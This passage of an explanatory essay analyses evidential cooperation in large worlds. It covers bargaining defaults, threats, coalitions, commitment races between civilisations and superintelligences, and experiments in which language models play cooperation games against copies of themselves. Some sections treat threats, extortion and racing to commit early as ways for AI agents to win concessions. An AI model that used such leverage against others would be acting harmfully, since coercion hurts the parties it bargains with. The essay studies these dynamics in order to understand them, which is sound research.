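Suppose the second agent in the two-region example thinks that the first, out of ordinary generosity, would have chosen *x* = 4 even without ECL. The second agent then takes the default to be (4, 6.8), because it would already have received 1.8 from the first agent's region. Both agents apply the Nash rule, but the first measures gains from (5, 5). Their totals are 5.47 and 6.97, and the first agent's gain falls from 1.08 to 0.47. Almost nothing is wasted, but the second agent gets most of the benefit, even though neither agent demanded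 it. If the first agent likewise assumes that the second would have produced 2 units for it anyway, the two errors nearly cancel, and the totals are 6.09 and 6.15.

Threats could move the default much further. John Nash proposed in 1953 that each player should choose what it would do if talks failed based on how that would affect the agreement. Treutlein gives an example in which both players get 3 if they are selfish and 4 if they cooperate. The second player also has an action that would lower its own payoff from 3 to 2 and the first player's from 3 to −3. The Nash rule gives each player 4 if the default is the selfish outcome, but gives the first player 2.5 and the second 4.75 if the default is the threat. The first player's 2.5 is less than the 3 it would have got if both had been selfish.

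Treutlein proves that this compromise is still a dependency equilibrium, so his equilibrium condition can't exclude threats. He doubts that threats should count, because nobody in ECL makes an explicit threat, people often can't bind themselves to carry one out, and rational agents arguably shouldn't give in to coercion. But if imagined bargaining helps determine what similar agents choose, imagined threats might too. He leaves the question to future work.

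In the example, the first player's part in the compromise is the same under both defaults, and only the second player's part changes. If only the second player measures from the threat, the first player still ends up with 2.5. The second player hasn't made the first player yield, since the first player would have done the same anyway.

### Disagreement about who takes part and what they can do

The mismatch with the largest loss is in the table's last row, where the first agent cooperates with a partner that doesn't take part and loses nearly 2 units. The result is the same if the second agent wants to help but can't do anything for the first agent's values in its region, and the first agent doesn't know this. An agent with many partners can tolerate some mistakes like these, but not a systematic mistake about which sets of values have supporters who will reciprocate.

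Partners may also disagree about whom to include. In another of Treutlein's examples, three players get 5, 5 and 15 if all are selfish. A compromise among all three would give them 6, 6 and 17. But the first two share some aims and can get 8 each by cooperating only with each other. The third then gets only 5, because it no longer benefits from their selfish choices. No compromise that gives the third player at least 15 can also give the first two 8 each, which they could get without the third.

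A compromise is unstable if some group can do better by splitting off, and the Nash rule sometimes picks unstable compromises. Treutlein shows that a stable compromise always exists when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's actions, provided that, if a group splits off, the remaining players make their own efficient arrangements and don't retaliate. To guarantee stability, he suggests a default that gives each player what it could get if the others formed whichever efficient arrangements were worst for it. In the three-player example, this would give the third player a default much lower than 15, so that player would have reason to dispute the choice of default. The Center on Long-Term Risk cautions that including more participants is not always better.

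If payoffs are not a sum of separate contributions from each agent, mismatches can waste effort. Suppose two agents both want the universe to contain a great library and a great garden, and a second of either adds nothing. If both build libraries, one is wasted, even though neither agent was trying to gain an advantage over the other.

### Committing early to a favourable rule

Suppose the second agent in the two-region example follows the Nash rule, and the first binds itself to the division that leaves the second with 5. The first agent then keeps 3.54 units in its own region instead of 3.04, and its total rises from 6.08 to 6.57. It would also get 6.57 if it decided this at the last moment.

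If the second agent could see the commitment, the first could gain more by binding itself to share only if the second also produced 3.54 units for it. The second would do no worse by accepting than by refusing, so the first could get almost 7.07. The additional half unit comes from changing what the second agent does, so an agent doing only ECL can't gain it by committing early, though it may still be tempted to give less.

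Whether the first agent should give less depends on what its choice is evidence of about the second agent's choice. If the second agent tends to adopt the same rule, the first has a reason to choose equal gains, since 6.18 is better than 6.08. The second has the same kind of reason to choose the Nash rule, but they can't both be right that the other will match them. Treutlein lists as an open question whether anyone can rigorously justify the inference "if I choose the Nash rule, others probably will too."

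The second agent might instead share the first's motive. If the first takes the most favourable terms, that may be evidence that the second does the same. The first agent gains 0.50 units by being greedy in its own region but loses 0.54 if the second is greedy too. It should hold back only if its greed raises the chance of the second's by more than about 92 percentage points. By comparison, about 65 points are enough to make following the Nash rule better than being selfish. In a large population, the same thresholds apply to *k*, the strength of an agent's evidence about the other side relative to its own. Many agents similar enough to cooperate would therefore not be similar enough to keep to impartial terms, and would tilt the compromise in their own favour. The abstract commitment that *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* proposes doesn't remove this temptation, because it leaves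 open how to combine the partners' values.

All of this assumes that the second agent's choice doesn't respond to the first agent's commitment, which Treutlein warns may be hard to guarantee. To judge what a similar agent will do given what I do, I have to work through its reasoning while it works through mine. He suggests that my commitment to respond to others in a certain way may therefore influence what I should expect them to do.

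## Whether correlation can be kept apart from prediction

An agent that works through a similar agent's reasoning is already predicting that agent. Scott Buresh, one of the friends in Hofstadter's game, did this without seeming to notice. In his explanation, which Oesterheld quotes, Buresh assumed that everyone went through the same mental process as he did. He wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, so he expected six or seven people to cooperate. He then worked out that defecting against such a group would earn him about three times as much as cooperating, so he defected. When he heard that most of the others had defected too, he was furious.

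Buresh used his similarity to the others to make a forecast and then chose as if the forecast were fixed. If the others reasoned as he did, they would also treat their forecasts as fixed, and nobody would cooperate.

Mixing similarity with prediction could make commitment races possible as well as spoil cooperation. A commitment race requires agents that respond to each other's commitments, and agents that predict each other can do this. Whether Nguyen is right that races make little sense in ECL therefore depends on how far similarity can be separated from prediction.

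### Two ways for choices to be linked

*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* says that ECL is typically not the same thing as acausal trade, and refers readers to an account that separates correlation from reciprocity. In that account, two civilisations meet once through a wormhole, and each sends one person to play a game. A player who cooperates dies with probability 1%. A player who defects causes the other to die with probability 2%. Defecting is safer whatever the other player does, but there are three reasons to cooperate anyway:

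- *Kindness* (*K*) is how much a player values the other's survival compared with her own.
- *Correlation* (*C*) is how much likelier the other is to cooperate if she does, because they decide in similar ways.
- *Reciprocity* (*R*) is how much likelier the other is to cooperate if she does, because the other predicts her choice and acts on the prediction.

She should cooperate if *K* + *C* + *R* is more than the loss from cooperating divided by the benefit, which is 1/2 here. In the helping game the threshold is 1/3, so values of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.2 would be enough together but not individually.

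This account's author later said that "similarity" would have been a better name for *C*, since reciprocity also correlates the players' choices. Oesterheld likewise observes that in trade, if each agent cooperates exactly when the other does, this mirroring can itself create a correlation between them. He treats superrationality as a possible special case of trade, but the wormhole example's author thinks neither kind of link is a subset of the other.

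In the helping game, it hardly matters to a player which kind of link she has to her partner, because helping is worthwhile whether the partner is similar to her or reciprocates. In the demand game, the two kinds of link can favor opposite choices. Suppose her partner either reasons exactly as she does and makes the same claim, or predicts her claim and makes whichever claim is best for himself in response. A partner who predicts her claim will make a fair claim if hers is high and a high claim if hers is fair.

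| Chance that my partner foresees my claim and responds | I expect from claiming high | I expect from claiming fair |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5 |
| 25% | 2 | 4.25 |
| 50% | 4 | 3.5 |
| 75% | 6 | 2.75 |
| 100% | 8 | 2 |

The high claim is better once this chance exceeds 5/11, or about 45%. Adding prediction can therefore give similar agents a reason to commit first when they would otherwise have shared equally. The calculation assumes that the partner adapts to whatever it foresees. The high claim would be less attractive if the partner predicted my claim but sometimes refused unfair ones.

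### Nguyen's doubt

Nguyen isn't sure that ECL and prediction-based trade are sharply distinct. As she describes it, ECL uses the correlation between my decision and the other agent's decision, while prediction-based trade uses the correlation between my decision and the other agent's *prediction* of it, which the other agent intuitively controls less than its own decision. She doesn't think this difference looks fundamental, though it seems to matter in practice. She wonders whether there are cases in between, but doesn't know of any.

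She also points out that ECL can involve some of the same circular reasoning as trade. When I ask whether the other agent is more likely to cooperate if I do, the answer may depend partly on the other agent asking the same question about me.

A reader of the wormhole account raised a related objection that people often rely on habits learned from dealing with others, and that anyone who follows such a habit implicitly predicts that a new partner will resemble the old ones. The author replied that a person may have learned to be kind in circumstances where others are kind. The link between that person's kindness and other people's then comes from a pressure to predict others and respond, and the author would count it as reciprocity.

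The same account contains what looks like an intermediate case, in which the partner predicts badly. Suppose that a partner can tell only that I am one of 1,000 agents who tend to overthink. Each of the 1,000 plays the helping game with a partner like this, who helps with a probability equal to the share of the group that it expects will help. My decision to help is evidence that 50 more of us help, including me. If the partners' beliefs about the group are accurate, each member becomes five percentage points more likely to receive help. The 50 extra helpers give up 50 in total, and the group receives 150.

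My choice is then evidence about agents who resemble me, and our partners respond to what agents like us do. Helping makes sense if I care about the whole group, but if I care only about myself, I give up 1 for an expected return of 0.15. The author thinks the weakest step is the assumption that a partner who can't identify me will still have accurate beliefs about agents like me.

A partner like this could also bring back a race between groups. In the demand game, its best choice is to yield if it expects more than 60% of the group to claim high, and to claim high if it expects less than that. Members of a group known for high claims would therefore get 8 each time, while members of a group known for fair claims would get 2. One member can't create such a reputation alone, but members whose choices are linked might create one together.

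In commitment races, whether we call the link between agents' choices correlation or prediction matters less than whether anyone would act differently after foreseeing a different choice. That depends on how much each side can know.

### Three pairs of agents

| | Who can respond to whom | Whose choice is still evidence about the other | Who can win concessions by committing early |
|---|---|---|---|
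| Two equally ignorant civilisations | Neither to the other | Both | Neither |
| A civilisation and a superintelligence that can predict it | The superintelligence to the civilisation | The civilisation's | The civilisation |
| Two superintelligences that can model each other | Each to the other | Either's, if the other's policy depends on it | Either |

ECL best fits the case of two equally ignorant civilisations. In Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL*, Alice chooses in the helping game between refusing outright and following a procedure that looks for a fair and efficient joint policy, one that both she and Bob would naturally think of. She relies on the correlation between their decisions to use the procedure, and neither needs to know what the other decided.

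Binding themselves early may preserve this evidence, as it does for any agent that expects to learn too much, but it can't make the other side give way if that side stays ignorant of the commitment. If one civilisation commits to a high claim today and the other later builds an AI that can work this out, the AI may yield, just as Kokotajlo's older agent yielded to a younger one it had foreseen. Two civilisations that know nothing about each other could therefore still race if they expect their successors to know a great deal. Nguyen's claim is reliable only where nobody will ever respond to the other side's commitment.

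**A civilisation and a superintelligence that can predict it.** Suppose the superintelligence already knows for certain what the civilisation will do in the helping game. Its own choice gives it no further evidence about the civilisation, so under EDT it refuses to help. A civilisation that understands this expects to lose 1 by helping, so it also refuses. Cooperation fails even though neither side hurried, made a threat or committed to anything.

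The superintelligence might have other reasons to help. It may know everything about this civilisation and still be ignorant of many others. Promoting this civilisation's values could then be evidence that distant agents with those values promote the superintelligence's values. If it is updateless, it may also follow a policy that looked good before it made the prediction.

Reciprocity offers another way out. Oesterheld mentions a form of acausal trade in which one agent observes the other's behaviour, so only the observed agent needs a model of its partner. Here the civilisation would need to know enough about the superintelligence to expect it to reward help with help. Its situation would then resemble Newcomb's problem, where taking one box is evidence that the predictor has already filled it. But Newcomb's problem stipulates that the predictor rewards one-boxers, whereas a distant superintelligence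 would need a reason to reward help. It gains from a policy of doing so only if the civilisation's beliefs about its policy depend on what that policy actually is.

Oesterheld adds that a trading agent would do even better to defect against a partner that cooperates unconditionally. This is a problem for the advice to commit to helping before learning too much. The commitment protects cooperation between two ignorant civilisations, but a predictor may respond to it by taking the help and giving nothing back. A civilisation that doesn't know which kind of partner it has must weigh the risk of being exploited if it commits against the risk of losing cooperation if it doesn't.

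Early commitment is more attractive to the civilisation in the demand game. If it commits to a high claim and the superintelligence adapts, the civilisation gets 8 and the superintelligence, though far more capable, gets 2. The superintelligence could protect itself by committing to a high claim before it looks at the civilisation's claim. But the civilisation can't observe that commitment and may claim high anyway, which would leave both with nothing.

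Two superintelligences that can model each other can respond to each other's decisions only if they escape the loop in which each must work out the other's decision first. One writer argues that they could do this by writing proofs about each other instead of running simulations, using a result called Payor's lemma.

Let *x* be the statement that both agents help, and let □*x* mean that *x* is provable. Suppose the agents' rules guarantee *x* whenever "□*x* implies *x*" is provable. If *x* is true, then "□*x* implies *x*" is also true. So a proof of *x* would also give a proof of "□*x* implies *x*", and the rules would make *x* true. This argument proves that □*x* implies *x*, so the rules guarantee *x* and both agents help.

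The proof works for any statement the agents substitute for *x*. In the demand game, *x* could be that both claim fair, or that the first claims high and the second claims fair. The lemma shows how agents with suitable rules can reach an outcome without looping endlessly, but it doesn't determine which outcome they should choose. An agent can still gain by fixing its rule before it models its partner, if the partner then adapts. All the conditions for a race can be met here.

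Similarity might still restrain two agents that can predict each other because, as Wei Dai noticed, an agent that rushes to commit has evidence that a similar partner is rushing too. Such a pair is also best placed to use safe Pareto improvements, which need agents that can verify facts about each other, so the capacity that makes a race possible could also help limit its damage.

### Norms instead of pairwise deals

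The writer who recommends proofs thinks a civilisation should work out what a great many distant civilisations value, so that many of them reward it at once, rather than focus on dealings between pairs. Together these civilisations might form something like a society, with norms that each member influences a little, for instance by refusing certain kinds of trade. The writer calls this *acausal normalcy* and suggests that moral philosophy has been a rough attempt to discover such norms.

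The main example is respect for boundaries, such as a cell membrane, a garden fence or a national border. Such a norm would require a civilisation to get another's consent before entering the other's region or filling it with copies of itself. The writer expects such norms to be widely acceptable because living things depend on boundaries.

If this is right, racing would be less attractive. A civilisation that tried to extort a concession would face many others that had decided by their own reasoning to refuse. The refusers wouldn't have to be a majority, since three eighths of partners was the limit for outright refusal in the demand game. The writer also thinks the norms probably allow civilisations time to work them out, since nearly everyone would prefer that. One civilisation among billions would gain little by committing early to a norm that favoured it.

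But a norm about boundaries doesn't settle how to divide ten units that both sides can reasonably claim. Agents that agree never to bully each other may disagree about what counts as bullying, as Kokotajlo's two AIs did. Rewarding those who follow a norm also requires some knowledge of what they did, so enforcement again depends on prediction. Another reader worried that a civilisation that knows it is the strongest gains little from a norm against crushing others, while a weak one gains a great deal, and doubted that uncertainty about who is strongest would fully make up for the difference.

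The writer doesn't claim that the norms are irresistible. Humans often treat each other badly, and the writer strongly suspects that AIs wouldn't discover and obey such norms automatically. Acausal normalcy gives a reason to expect fewer races, though not zero, among agents that have thought about the matter and have something to lose.

### What language models can show

Researchers have started to study these questions in language models, which can be paired with copies of themselves. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) is about agents whose interests partly agree and partly conflict, and who influence each other without communication or any other causal action. In a comment on someone else's experiments, Chan distinguishes a model's inclination to cooperate from its ability to do so successfully. A model that expects other models to reason as it does may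 cooperate with one that doesn't, and be exploited. He saw some evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5 was vulnerable to this. In the helping game, a model exploited in this way would get −1 while its partner got 3.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defect in social dilemmas played once, whether or not they reason before answering. Information about the partner can lead models to cooperate. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel) analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven models. Models that seemed to favour copies of themselves were responding to the correlation they inferred, and cooperated just as much with a correlated stranger. The models also differed substantially from one another.

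Even a single model may reason inconsistently. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told models how similar the other agent was to them, as a percentage. In one run at 80%, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 calculated that cooperating was worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, and cooperated. In another run at 80%, it argued that both players would see that defecting was always better, and defected. It made the same argument in a run at 100%.

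The figure "60% similar" is also ambiguous. Haiku's numbers fit a game in which a player gives up 1 so that the other gains 2. If the figure means a 60% chance that both make the same choice, cooperating is worth 1.2 and defecting 1.8. If it means that the other's choice is certain to match the player's 60% of the time and is independent of it the rest of the time, cooperating is better by 0.2. Another model in the same work reasoned in the second way at 60% and cooperated.

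Training can change how a model reasons about such games. In one experiment, Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.6 played a prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself. The training compared 16 attempts at a time and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If 12 attempts cooperate and 4 defect, the experiment's payoffs give a cooperator an average of 0.47 against the others and a defector 1.6. Training therefore favours defection, even though each attempt would earn 1 if all cooperated and nothing if all defected. Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory (CDT) as the correct decision theory. The experimenters designed the set-up to make this effect easy to observe, and they had no good estimate of its size in ordinary training.

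None of this measures how strongly distant agents are correlated with us. Language models learn from overlapping collections of human writing, and Kimi's reasoning referred to Hofstadter and superrationality by name. If two models respond alike to a puzzle discussed in their training data, that is little evidence of how distant agents who never encountered that writing would respond. The results could still matter for future AIs that descend from these models and have to deal with each other.

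We can't infer why someone cooperated from the fact that they did. For example, one of Hofstadter's friends cooperated because he didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. An experiment also can't show that cooperating was right. Oesterheld points out that a causal decision theorist can always reply that the other player would have cooperated anyway, even if that player was an exact copy.

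Experiments could at least separate similarity from prediction. The demand game would work better for this than the prisoner's dilemma, where a model has the same reason to cooperate with a similar partner as with one that reciprocates. In the demand game, a model should claim 5 if it thinks its partner is similar to it, and 8 if it expects its partner to predict its claim and adapt.
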